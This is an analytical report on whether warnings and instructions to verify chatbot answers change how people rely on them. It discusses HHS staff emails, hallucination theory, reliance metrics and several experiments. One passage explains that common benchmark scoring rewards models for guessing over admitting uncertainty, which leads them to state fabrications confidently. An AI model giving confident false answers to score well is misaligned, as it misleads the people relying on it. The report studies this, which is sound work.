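# Whether instructions to verify chatbot answers change how people rely on them

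## What an instruction to verify asks of the reader

Chatbots such as ChatGPT give fluent answers, some of which are false. Employers, governments and the companies that make chatbots deal with this partly by telling people to check an answer before they use it. An instruction to verify is any message of this kind, whether it appears in a staff email, in a policy, on the screen or in the answer itself. These messages are easy to send, but researchers have only recently begun to test whether they change what people do with the answers.

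On September 9, 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the Food and Drug Administration and the agency that runs Medicare, sent its whole staff an instruction to verify chatbot answers. Deputy secretary Jim O'Neill announced in the message, titled "AI Deployment", that every employee could now use ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. In a privacy assessment from the end of August, HHS (2025) put the number of employees and contractors with accounts at 50,000 to 99,999 and listed expected uses ranging from drafting and translation to "Policy & Compliance Guidance".

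404 Media's *HHS Asks All Employees to Start Using ChatGPT* quotes the email, which includes a two-sentence warning. O'Neill told staff to "be skeptical of everything you read", watch for bias, and treat each answer as only a suggestion. He also told them to check original sources and consider counterarguments before making any significant decision. FedScoop's *HHS rolls out ChatGPT across the department* gives a matching account.

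These are four quite different demands. Skepticism is an attitude, and O'Neill asked employees to be skeptical of everything, which gives them no reason to examine one answer more closely than another. Watching for bias means looking for a flaw that may not show in a single answer. Treating an answer as a suggestion limits its weight in a decision, but a person can do that without checking the answer. Only the sentence about original sources and counterarguments describes something an observer could see an employee do. That sentence applies only to significant decisions, and the employee has to judge which ones those are.

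O'Neill was far more exact about what staff may type in, prohibiting Social Security numbers, bank account numbers, classified information and export-controlled data. An employee can tell much more easily whether she has obeyed a rule like that than whether she has been skeptical enough.

The email's advice is also slightly inconsistent. Right after the warning, O'Neill praised ChatGPT as "particularly good at summarizing long documents". But an employee who checks a summary against the original source has to read the long document, which the summary was supposed to spare her. O'Neill also suggested asking ChatGPT for "other views", so an employee could get counterarguments from the same chatbot and feel that she had complied. In its privacy assessment, HHS entered "N/A" for user training beyond security and privacy awareness. A privacy form isn't where one would expect to find a training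 plan, and HHS may have taught checking elsewhere, but the form doesn't indicate that staff had to learn it before they got access.

### Why a fluent answer can be false

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large amount of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how developers build one. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, often by predicting the next word, and an algorithm adjusts its internal connections whenever it makes a mistake. In post-training, developers reward the outputs they want and penalize the others. A company then builds a product around the model. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that adds a chat window, web access and filters to models of that kind.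 The aim of predicting the next word overlaps only partly with the aim of giving people accurate information.

People usually call a model's plausible falsehoods hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, although the birthday is in autumn.

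Their explanation has two parts. The first concerns facts without a pattern. Nothing in a person's name predicts a birthday, so a model that has not absorbed the date from its training text has 365 candidates that look equally good. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks, producing true statements and merely sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones. They prove that

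$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where err is the share of a model's output that is false and err_sort is the share of statements the same model would sort wrongly, in a test with half of each kind. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid to erroneous statements (1 to 364 for a birthday), and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match reality, which they argue is small after pre-training. A model that cannot sort true birthdays from false ones must therefore often state false ones. A related result puts a number on it: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if every sentence in the training text is true.

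A model could still learn in post-training to answer "I don't know", but the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose that test-setters announce a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1−*t*) points for each error. At a threshold of 0.9, each error loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the answer has more than a 90% chance of being right.

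Web search helps, but the incentive to guess remains when a search finds nothing firm. Anthropic's chatbot Claude can state false information with no sign that it needs checking, and Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that rates technology for families, concluded that search does not reliably fix this problem.

O'Neill sent staff a second instruction two months later, when HHS added Claude. He suggested that they "ask both and compare the responses", as Alder reported in *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*. Comparing answers is easy and catches some errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, they got three different wrong titles, so anyone comparing them would have known there was an error, though not what the right title was. But models also repeat errors from their training text, and two models that have learned the same common mistake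 will give the same wrong answer.

Hallucinations have become much rarer in some uses but persist in others. On a test of stroke-care conversations in Japanese, *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) counts nine responses with hallucinations from OpenAI's o3 model and two from GPT-5 in October 2025. In June 2026, the newer GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5 produced none. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming questions, many of them about things that do not exist or cannot be done. The largest models added details typical of real documentation to their inventions, such as a version number or a quotation from a vendor's manual. Even the model with the lowest hallucination rate made up functions of a standard programming library on a task that had a real solution.

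An instruction to verify is awkward to follow because a chatbot's errors are few and can look like the best-sourced parts of the text. Most checks will only confirm the answer.

### Automation bias

People also tend to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Psychologists studying cockpits and hospitals noticed this tendency long before chatbots and named it automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on software advice in hiring, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use the machine's cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias produces errors of omission and errors of commission. A recruiter makes an error of omission if she misses a forged certificate because the screening software didn't flag it. She makes an error of commission if she turns down a strong candidate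 because the software ranked him low, even though she has his excellent file open in front of her.

The effect can be large even among professionals. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that software had wrongly labeled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases.

Unlike a cockpit alarm, a chatbot supplies reasons along with its output. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* points out that a fluent explanation can make an answer seem more credible even when the reasoning is weak. Students may then accept advice because it is coherent, without evaluating it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI accumulated in the year before the report was published.

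### From noticing to a changed decision

An instruction to verify counters this tendency only if the reader notices it, becomes skeptical of the answer, tries to verify it, succeeds, and adjusts how much they rely on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of the experiments, distinguishes the last four steps, and this report adds the first. Each step can fail on its own, as these invented office cases show.

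1. The reader notices the instruction. An employee who joined HHS in November 2025 never received the September email, and her neighbor has seen the line at the edge of the chat window so often that he no longer reads it.
2. The instruction raises skepticism, meaning that the reader recognizes that an answer may be wrong or needs checking. A procurement officer knows perfectly well that ChatGPT makes mistakes. He asks it for a spending threshold and gets a figure with a section number and a quoted sentence, and it does not occur to him that this could be one of them.
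3. The reader attempts verification, that is, compares the answer with another source. A manager suspects that the summary of a 200-page report has left something out, but her meeting starts in ten minutes.
4. The verification succeeds: it correctly establishes whether the answer is right. An analyst opens the link under a statistic, sees that the report exists and covers the right subject, and moves on. The figure comes from a different year.
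5. The finding changes the decision. A budget clerk discovers that the ledger contradicts the chatbot's total, supposes that the ledger must be out of date, and sends the memo with the chatbot's number in it.

The clerk's behavior is plausible. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that some people in studies of automation follow a wrong recommendation even after looking at information that contradicts it. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which 77 people used a chatbot for quizzes, summaries and trip planning. The researchers had inserted false statements into the chatbot's answers. One habit that distinguished the people who over-relied on it most was accepting a false statement after visibly hesitating over it.

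In real failures, it is rarely so clear which step failed. Courts in several countries have sanctioned lawyers for filing documents with citations fabricated by a chatbot. In the Canadian case *Zhang v. Chen*, a judge ordered a lawyer to pay costs and audit all her files after she cited invented precedents in a custody dispute. By May 2026, a public database listed 1,434 cases of hallucinated material in legal proceedings. Looking up an invented citation would usually expose it, so in most of these cases probably nobody checked properly. It cannot be determined from the filings whether the lawyers never doubted the citations or doubted them but ran out of time.

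Because the steps come in sequence, readers lost at one step never reach the next. Suppose, for illustration, that four in five of the readers who reach each of the five steps complete it. Then about a third (0.8⁵) would correct a wrong answer. A larger, brighter warning that every reader noticed would raise this only to about 41% (0.8⁴). An employer who changes only the wording can mostly affect whether readers notice the warning and are skeptical of the answer, but does not change the time and skill that a check takes.

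The direction in which the decision changes also matters. Reliance means letting the chatbot's answer determine one's own answer or action. Over-reliance is following the chatbot when this does not improve the result or makes it worse, and under-reliance is rejecting its answer when following it would have helped. Appropriate reliance means following the good answers and rejecting the bad ones, so researchers count the two separately. An employee who reads O'Neill's email and stops using ChatGPT relies on it less, but she verifies nothing and gives up the good answers along with the bad ones.

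A fall in reliance does not prove that people checked the chatbot's answers, and little research has examined whether they do. Blanchard and colleagues tabulate 18 studies and mark all of them as examining reliance, but only six as examining verification and two as examining skepticism.

### Where instructions appear and what they say

People read a staff policy or an email away from the chatbot, perhaps weeks before they get an answer they need to check. A company's help page is also separate from the chatbot, and the reader has to look for it. A fixed line on the screen appears with every answer. Inside Telecom's *How to Correct ChatGPT When It's Wrong* gives ChatGPT's as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info". A sentence inside the answer is closest to the claim, but such sentences have become very rare in health answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging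 in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that the language models it tested attached a medical disclaimer to 26.3% of their answers to medical questions in 2022 and to 0.97% in 2025.

Instructions to verify vary in content at least as much as in where they appear. Some amount to a warning that the answer may be wrong. Mistral AI's *Can I trust the models' output?*, a help page of the French chatbot maker, recommends checking whether responses are accurate but gives no method. Others come closer to explaining what to check and how. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists the things to verify (quotes, data, technical information, references to documents) and tells readers to open the links themselves. Lisa Adriani, writing for the library of Quinnipiac University in Connecticut, goes further. She tells readers to find and read the full text of every citation, and to consult the original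 study for a scientific or medical claim, so they can tell when they have finished checking. O'Neill's email is mostly like Mistral's page, although its mention of original sources is closer to Adriani's advice.

A general warning is a fixed message that answers may be wrong, and it appears with right and wrong answers alike. If a reader believes that 95% of a chatbot's answers are right, even careful attention to the warning gives her no reason to lower that figure for the answer in front of her. The warning can teach a newcomer that chatbots make mistakes. After that, it may make people more cautious about every answer, but it cannot help them tell a bad answer from a good one. A review by Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures tested. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, but the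 evidence was limited.

A sentence inside the answer can avoid this limit because it can appear with some answers and not others. It helps only to the extent that the doubts a model expresses match its errors. In the programming tests in *Refusing the Impossible*, the two oldest models hedged 4% of their hallucinations. The three models that hallucinated least hedged 29%, which still left about seven in ten of their false answers without any sign of doubt.

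## How reliance is measured

To tell whether an instruction to verify changed someone's answer, a researcher has to know what that person would have answered without the chatbot. Researchers usually have participants answer a question alone, see the chatbot's advice, and then answer again. Psychologists developed this two-stage design to study advice between people, and *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI researchers adopted it. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used this design.

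Reliance can be measured only when a person's first answer differs from the chatbot's advice. Suppose a clerk thinks an invoice is payable within 30 days, ChatGPT gives the same figure, and she writes "30 days". Nobody can tell whether she relied on ChatGPT or on herself. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own, and leave it undefined when the two agree. This excludes few cases when the questions are hard. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people logic questions from the US law school admission test and photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. The researchers kept 87.1% of the law-test cases.

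If the clerk and ChatGPT disagree and ChatGPT is right, she can switch to its answer or keep her wrong one. If she is right, she can keep her answer or switch to the wrong one. On a question with more than two options, they may choose different wrong answers. Bo and colleagues count a switch from one wrong answer to another as over-reliance, because the advice brought no improvement. By that measure, she is right to reject the advice even though her answer stays wrong.

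Someone who is guessing may also switch answers by chance. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, correct for this on questions with two options. If a participant's confidence in her first answer is *c*, on a scale from 0 to 1, they expect her to switch by chance with probability (1 − *c*)/2. This probability ranges from zero for a participant who is certain to one half for one who has no idea.

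### What a single answer leaves out

In a one-stage design, researchers show the question and the advice together and record one answer. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) used this design in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asking 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable while showing them an AI's verdict. Participants agreed with the AI in 69.5% of cases, but some would have reached the same verdict alone, and the design can't show how many.

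*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) distinguishes two measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the advice, while the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which people changed their answer to match it. A one-stage design yields only the agreement fraction, which can be high even when people don't rely on the advice. For example, an expert who always knew the answer and never looked at the advice would still agree 90% of the time with a chatbot that is right 90% of the time.

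The two-stage design also distorts results, because making people think first changes what they do next. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave two well-known puzzles to 130 people. Some of them could click on prompts to get ChatGPT's answers, which were always correct. People who had ChatGPT available from the start scored 48.78%, while those who first had the chance to answer alone scored 66.67% and used about twice as many prompts. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that answering first can be a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes users think before they can take the machine's answer. They used the two-stage design anyway because paid online participants who see the advice at once have little reason to engage with the question, which can inflate over-reliance.

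Office workers often ask a chatbot before forming a view of their own. Participants in two-stage experiments have to answer first, so they probably read the chatbot's answers more carefully than office workers do. The difference in reliance between a group that saw an instruction and one that didn't is likely to be a better guide to workplace behavior than either group's level of reliance, though that difference may also be larger or smaller when people don't have to answer first.

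Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult outside sources, and Jones and colleagues excluded people who admitted doing so. This helps keep outside information from affecting the results, but a participant who rejects bad advice has then reconsidered the answer without checking it against another source, so these studies don't measure that kind of verification.

People also use chatbots for more than questions with one answer. Someone drafting a memo may go back and forth with the chatbot ten times, keep its structure and discard its figures. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest recording which sources people open and how much of the chatbot's text remains after they edit it. These records would suit office work better than tests with one right answer, but they wouldn't necessarily show overreliance, since people may keep text because it is good.

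### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can go part of the way toward the advice. Researchers capture this with the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

Suppose an employee expects 40 bids for a contract, ChatGPT predicts 60, and she settles on 45. The weight of advice is (45 − 40)/(60 − 40) = 0.25, so she moved a quarter of the way toward ChatGPT's prediction. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it completely.

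*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled data from 17,296 people. On average, people moved 48% of the way toward the advice when the advisor's description suggested high quality, 37% when it was neutral, and still 32% when it suggested low quality.

An average weight can mislead because a value of 0.5 might mean that everyone moved halfway to the chatbot's answer, or that half the participants ignored it and half copied it. Turning the weight into a yes-or-no measure of reliance requires a cutoff, and the result depends heavily on which cutoff is chosen. Bo and colleagues could classify 79.7% of the jar estimates as reliant if any movement counted, 60.7% if people had to move more than halfway, and 32.7% if they had to adopt the advice almost entirely.

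The weight also doesn't show whether the employee was right to change her guess. If 42 bids arrive, her first guess was off by two and her final one by three. The share of advice that people follow has the same problem. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow two-thirds of its recommendations. Their joint accuracy could range from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they follow.

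### Two rates and a ratio

Researchers therefore use two rates. The correct acceptance rate is the share of helpful advice that people follow, and the correct rejection rate is the share of unhelpful advice that they reject. (In the literature these are relative LLM reliance, or RLR, and relative self-reliance, or RSR.) In a two-stage experiment, both rates cover disagreements only:

$$A = \frac{\text{helpful advice followed}}{\text{all helpful advice}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{unhelpful advice rejected}}{\text{all unhelpful advice}}$$

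A person who follows every answer has a perfect *A* and an *R* of zero, and a person who rejects every answer has the reverse. Appropriate reliance requires both *A* and *R* to be high.

Bo and colleagues combine the two measures into one score, the appropriate reliance ratio, *A*/(1 − *R*), which divides the share of good advice that people follow by the share of bad advice that they follow. At a ratio of 1, people follow good and bad advice equally often. A higher ratio means that they are more selective, which seems to be what an instruction to verify should achieve.

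But the ratio can rise while decisions get worse. Imagine 100 pieces of good advice and 100 pieces of bad advice. Without a warning, people follow 80 of the good ones and 40 of the bad ones, a ratio of 2. With a warning, they follow 30 of the good ones and 10 of the bad ones, a ratio of 3. They reject 30 more pieces of bad advice but also 50 more pieces of good advice, so their correct decisions fall from 140 to 120. Someone who follows a single piece of good advice and rejects everything else has an infinite ratio. Real data can show a milder version of this problem. When Bo and colleagues colored the chatbot's less certain words, the ratio on the law questions rose from 1.17 to 1.35 while correct acceptance fell from 66% to 52%, though neither change was statistically significant.

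### The break-even rule

Most warnings that make people reject more bad advice will also make them reject some good advice. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the chatbot is the wrong one to follow. Let *e* be the share of disagreements in which following it is a mistake. The rate of right decisions is then

$$(1-e)\,A + e\,R.$$

Suppose that a warning lowers *A* by *a* and raises *R* by *b*. The rate of right decisions changes by −(1 − *e*)*a* + *eb*. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the warning helps only when *eb* is larger than (1 − *e*)*a*, which rearranges to

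$$e > \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Suppose staff in an office disagree with a chatbot 100 times. Without a warning, they accept 80% of the good advice and reject 40% of the bad. With a warning, they accept 70% of the good advice and reject 60% of the bad. Acceptance of good advice falls by 10 points and rejection of bad advice rises by 20, so the warning breaks even when 10/(10 + 20), or one-third, of the advice is bad, and helps only when the share is higher.

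| Right decisions per 100 disagreements | Following is a mistake in 50 | Following is a mistake in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the warning | 40 + 20 = 60 | 72 + 4 = 76 |
| With the warning | 35 + 30 = 65 | 63 + 6 = 69 |

In each sum, the first number is the number of times staff followed good advice, and the second is the number of times they rejected bad advice. The warning affects staff the same way in both offices, but it leads to five more right decisions in one and seven fewer in the other.

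This is a problem for general warnings, which may just make people more cautious about every answer. If a warning lowers acceptance as much as it raises rejection (*a* = *b*), the break-even point is 50%, so the warning helps only where following the chatbot would be a mistake in more than half of all disagreements.

An employer can't read *e* off a chatbot's overall error rate, however. Consider yes-or-no questions and a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, and assume that people and chatbot make their errors independently. An employee who is right 90% of the time will be wrong where the chatbot is right on 9.5% of questions, and right where it is wrong on 4.5%. So *e* is 4.5/14, about 32%, even though the chatbot errs on only 5% of questions. For a specialist who is right 99% of the time, *e* is about 84%, and for a newcomer who is right 60% of the time it is about 7%. If the office's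 warning changed everyone's rates by the same amounts, it would help the specialist considerably, make almost no difference to the first employee and hurt the newcomer. (In practice people and chatbots probably stumble over some of the same hard questions, which would change these figures.)

By the same arithmetic, a team can become more accurate without getting better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. In the used-car experiment the AI was right on 75% of all trials, so a one-point rise in acceptance of correct advice raised accuracy three times as much as a one-point rise in rejection of wrong advice. When Mishra and colleagues added explanations and separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, people accepted correct advice more often (77.4%, up from 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%). Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%,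 almost exactly as if people had agreed with the AI more often regardless of whether it was right. Schoeffer et al. make the general point in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that following an AI more "blindly" can raise expected accuracy.

The two mistakes rarely cost the same. If following a bad answer costs *k* times as much as rejecting a good one, the warning helps when

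$$e > \frac{a}{a+kb}.$$

In the office where following the chatbot is a mistake in only 10 of 100 disagreements, the warning makes staff reject nine more good answers and two more bad ones. If rejecting a good answer wastes an hour and following a bad one takes ten hours to put right, the warning wastes nine hours and saves twenty, and the break-even point drops from 33% to about 5%. Rejecting a good answer can also do more harm than following a bad one, for instance when an employee dismisses a filing deadline that the chatbot correctly identified. In the office with 50 mistakes, the warning makes staff reject five more good answers and ten more bad ones, so it does more harm than good if rejecting a good answer is more than twice as harmful as following a bad one.

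Guo and colleagues also argue for weighing errors by their consequences. If neither the person nor the AI knows anything useful about a question, every level of reliance leads to about equally bad decisions, so there is little reason to criticize someone for relying too much. The rule above counts only the consequences of the decision, not the time spent checking.

### Why ratings cannot replace behavior

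Asking people how much they trust a chatbot is much easier than having them answer every question twice. Jones and colleagues did both. In their first experiment, 123 students discussed five questions with an advisor that was really OpenAI's GPT-4.5. For one group, the model argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students saw the correct answer every time. Afterwards, this group rated their likelihood of following such an advisor in real life at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them had taken its answer on the fifth question. They were very unsure about that question to begin with, but 61% is still more than the roughly 40% that chance switching would explain.

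Trust ratings are somewhat useful for measuring reliance. *Show me the evidence* (2026), which describes a fact-checking experiment, reports a correlation of 0.425 between trust in the AI and following its advice. People who trusted the AI less also used the underlying evidence more, and one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". But trust accounted for only 18% of the variation in following the advice, leaving much of it to other causes, such as time pressure or the difficulty of the question.

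Convenience may be one reason people rely on AI even when they distrust it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students thought aloud and gave interviews about answers from AI and from human experts. They named hallucinations and weak mathematics as reasons to distrust AI but still relied on it heavily. They trusted the experts more, though they faced social barriers to asking them. A survey of such students after they were told to verify answers might find plenty of skepticism, but that would not show that they had changed their habits.

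Confidence is also a poor substitute. On Bo and colleagues' law questions, people's confidence rose more after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones. Satisfaction has a similar problem. An employee who follows a false answer and never finds out has no reason to be less satisfied than one who followed a true answer, and may well be happier than one who spent twenty minutes discovering that the chatbot was wrong.

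## Experiments on general warnings and reminders to check

The simplest instruction to verify is one sentence attached to every answer. In their experiment with law questions and jars, Bo and colleagues compared such a sentence with two interventions that were more elaborate.

The researchers divided 400 people into four groups. Everyone answered two law-test questions with five options each, and estimated the number of chickpeas in one jar (403) and jellybeans in another (856). After each first answer, participants read a recommended answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o with a few sentences of reasoning, and then answered again. Correct answers earned a small bonus. The researchers chose the quality of the advice at random. Half of the advice on the law questions was wrong, and the advice on the jars ranged from far too low to far too high.

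A control group saw the advice unchanged. For the disclaimer group, the researchers added the same reminder to all advice, right or wrong: "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". The reminder also said that the chatbot "may not have complete information about your context". A third group saw the chatbot's less certain words in color, with red for words the model had given a probability below about 37% and pink for those between about 37% and 61%. The last group had to work out the recommendation for themselves, because the advice on the law questions gave reasons for an option without naming it, and the advice on the jars stopped before the last step of the calculation.

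The table shows how often each group followed good advice and rejected bad advice. The last column uses the break-even rule to give the share of disagreements in which following the chatbot must be a mistake before the measure does more good than harm. For the jars, people count as following the advice if they moved more than halfway toward it.

| | Good advice followed | Bad advice rejected | Ratio | Break-even share |
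|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Law questions** | | | | |
| Control | 66% | 44% | 1.17 | |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 | 0% |
| Uncertain words colored | 52% | 62% | 1.35 | 44% |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 63% | 1.54 | 30% |
| **Jars** | | | | |
| Control | 80% | 39% | 1.32 | |
| Disclaimer | 74% | 47% | 1.38 | 43% |
| Uncertain words colored | 80% | 42% | 1.37 | 0% |
| Answer left implicit | 45% | 55% | 1.01 | 69% |

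On the law questions, the disclaimer was the only measure that raised both rates. If the figures are right, it helps however good the chatbot is. The other two measures involve a trade. In an office where following the chatbot is a mistake in 20 of every 100 disagreements, these rates would give 62 right decisions with no intervention, 68 with the disclaimer, 59 with the implicit answer and 54 with the colored words. The experiment itself was kinder to all three, because following the advice was a mistake in about 63% of disagreements. (Participants' first answers were wrong 64% of the time and half the advice was right, so advice could help in 32% of all cases, while people disagreed with it in 87%.)

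The evidence for the disclaimer is weaker than the table suggests. Its ratio differs from the control group's at p = 0.04, so if the disclaimer had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time. But Bo and colleagues ran 36 such tests, counting every measure, group and cutoff, and, as they acknowledge, did not correct for the number of tests. Chance alone would put about two of the 36 below 0.05. Eight fell below it, so chance probably doesn't explain them all, but the 0.04 result is among those more likely to be due to chance. The tests also appear to be one-sided, since groups with the same rounded rate have p-values of 0.4 or 0.5, where a two-sided test would give something near 1. A two-sided test would give the disclaimer a p-value of roughly 0.08.

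The rise in the share of good advice that people followed, from 66% to 71%, is even less certain. Each percentage is based on only about 64 answers, so the rise amounts to three answers, and the data are also compatible with a true fall of ten points. In that case, the disclaimer's break-even point would be 10/22, or 45%, about the same as for colored words.

On the jars, the disclaimer didn't significantly improve the ratio at any cutoff. People who saw it moved less toward the advice on average (p = 0.03), and they seem to have relied less on both good and bad advice. Leaving out the last step of the calculation did much worse. Its break-even point was 69%, so it would help only people whose own judgment is considerably better than the chatbot's. Bo and colleagues suspect that many participants didn't think the advice was worth the effort of doing the sum.

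The disclaimer helped on the law questions, which is a little odd because the researchers had asked participants not to consult outside sources, so they could not verify answers in the usual sense. They could, however, reread the question. A law-test passage contains everything needed to judge the answer, so a second look can expose a bad argument. In a photograph of a jar, most of the beans are hidden behind other beans, so someone who doubts the chatbot's estimate has little to test it against. This difference would explain how an unchanging disclaimer could make people more selective on the law questions but only more cautious on the bean estimates. The disclaimer does not identify which answers are wrong, but it may prompt people to use information they already have.

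Participants who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as the control group did, whereas the implicit answer nearly doubled the relative time spent on the jars. When people followed advice on the law questions, only the disclaimer group gained less confidence after bad advice than after good advice (p = 0.04).

### Low trust and the medical students

ChatGPT's own warning had no visible effect on how often medical students changed their diagnoses. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 fourth-year students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After students chose one, they read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other was correct, and could then change their answer. One group saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." displayed prominently with the explanation, and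 the other group did not. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.3% of cases without the warning and in 15.9% with it.

Kıyak and colleagues conclude that the students already had such a low opinion of ChatGPT that a warning could hardly lower it further, which they call a "behavioural floor". Their main evidence is the students' average weight of advice of 0.15, half the 0.30 that the researchers take from earlier work.

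This comparison is weaker than it looks because students chose between only two diagnoses. Switching gives a weight of 1 and staying gives 0, so the average weight is the share of cases in which students switched and gives no information beyond the 15%. A student who came to find ChatGPT's view somewhat more plausible but kept her diagnosis counts as having ignored the advice completely, whereas on a numerical question she would have moved her answer part of the way toward it.

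The result is also very imprecise. Kıyak and colleagues report that the odds of switching were 1.09 times as high with the warning as without it, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 2.59. Starting from 15.3%, that interval corresponds to a switching rate of roughly 8% to 32% with the warning. The warning could have halved or doubled the number of students who gave in to ChatGPT, so the data don't establish that 15% is a floor.

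Kıyak and colleagues deliberately built each case to fit both diagnoses, so switching from one to the other made a student's answer neither better nor worse. The experiment therefore measures how much ChatGPT swayed the students, but not whether they relied on it too much or too little. The ambiguity is also a possible reason, besides distrust of ChatGPT, that few students switched. Students who had just weighed two plausible diagnoses may have already considered most of what ChatGPT then told them. Attributing the same explanations to a senior physician would help separate the two reasons. If just as few students switched, ChatGPT's reputation would explain little of the original result.

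The warning may have had a small effect on students' thinking. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who didn't. This difference may be noise (p = 0.059), but it is consistent with the warning leading some students to explain their disagreement without changing what they decided.

An earlier experiment suggests that a reminder may still have some effect on people who distrust chatbots. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave computer science students at a Canadian university a GPT-4 tutor for a bonus assignment on databases, which 199 of them completed. Beforehand, the students rated their trust in chatbots' accuracy at only 3.15 out of 7. For some, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy".

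The students answered the first question alone and then revised their answers after consulting the tutor, which often didn't help. They could select any number of five options, one of which was "None of these", and they tended to ask whether a particular option was right, which makes a chatbot more likely to agree. Revising lowered their marks by an average of 0.10 out of 1.0, while their confidence rose by almost one point out of seven. Students who saw reminders lost 0.05 marks and the others lost 0.14 (p = 0.06). Those with reminders also changed slightly fewer choices (1.04 against 1.26, p = 0.19) and wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words compared with 22 (p = 0.03). Bo, Kumar and colleagues suggest that the reminders led students to explain themselves more fully.

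The researchers conclude that the disclaimers improved performance, but a p-value of 0.06 doesn't justify so firm a conclusion. The tutor did more harm than good on this question, so anything that made students listen to it less would have protected their marks, even if they ignored it completely. The results on this question therefore can't show whether the disclaimers would also have put students off good advice.

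These students could have checked the tutor against their lecture slides, and one wrote that they still felt the need to. Others didn't see checking as their job. They asked for citations, accuracy figures or the professor's guarantee, and one wanted a promise that any mistakes would be "on [LLM Tutor] and not on me".

### Doubting the source and doubting the claim

A warning that lowers people's opinion of chatbots is useful only if it leads them to doubt the false statements rather than the true ones. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, found some evidence that it does. They showed 419 people 18 answers each from ChatGPT: six genuine, six with subtle fabrications and six with glaring ones. In one example, the genuine answer said a color was white, the subtle fabrication called it a "pale violet hue", and the glaring one said it was neon green and a secret of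 the world's space agencies. One group saw every answer tagged with the warning "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

With the warning tag, people recognized 32% of the subtle fabrications as inaccurate, up from 25%, and 57% of the glaring ones, up from 48%. Their ratings of the genuine answers barely changed, from 3.98 to 4.00 out of 5. The general warning appears to have made people better at spotting fabrications without making them more suspicious of genuine answers.

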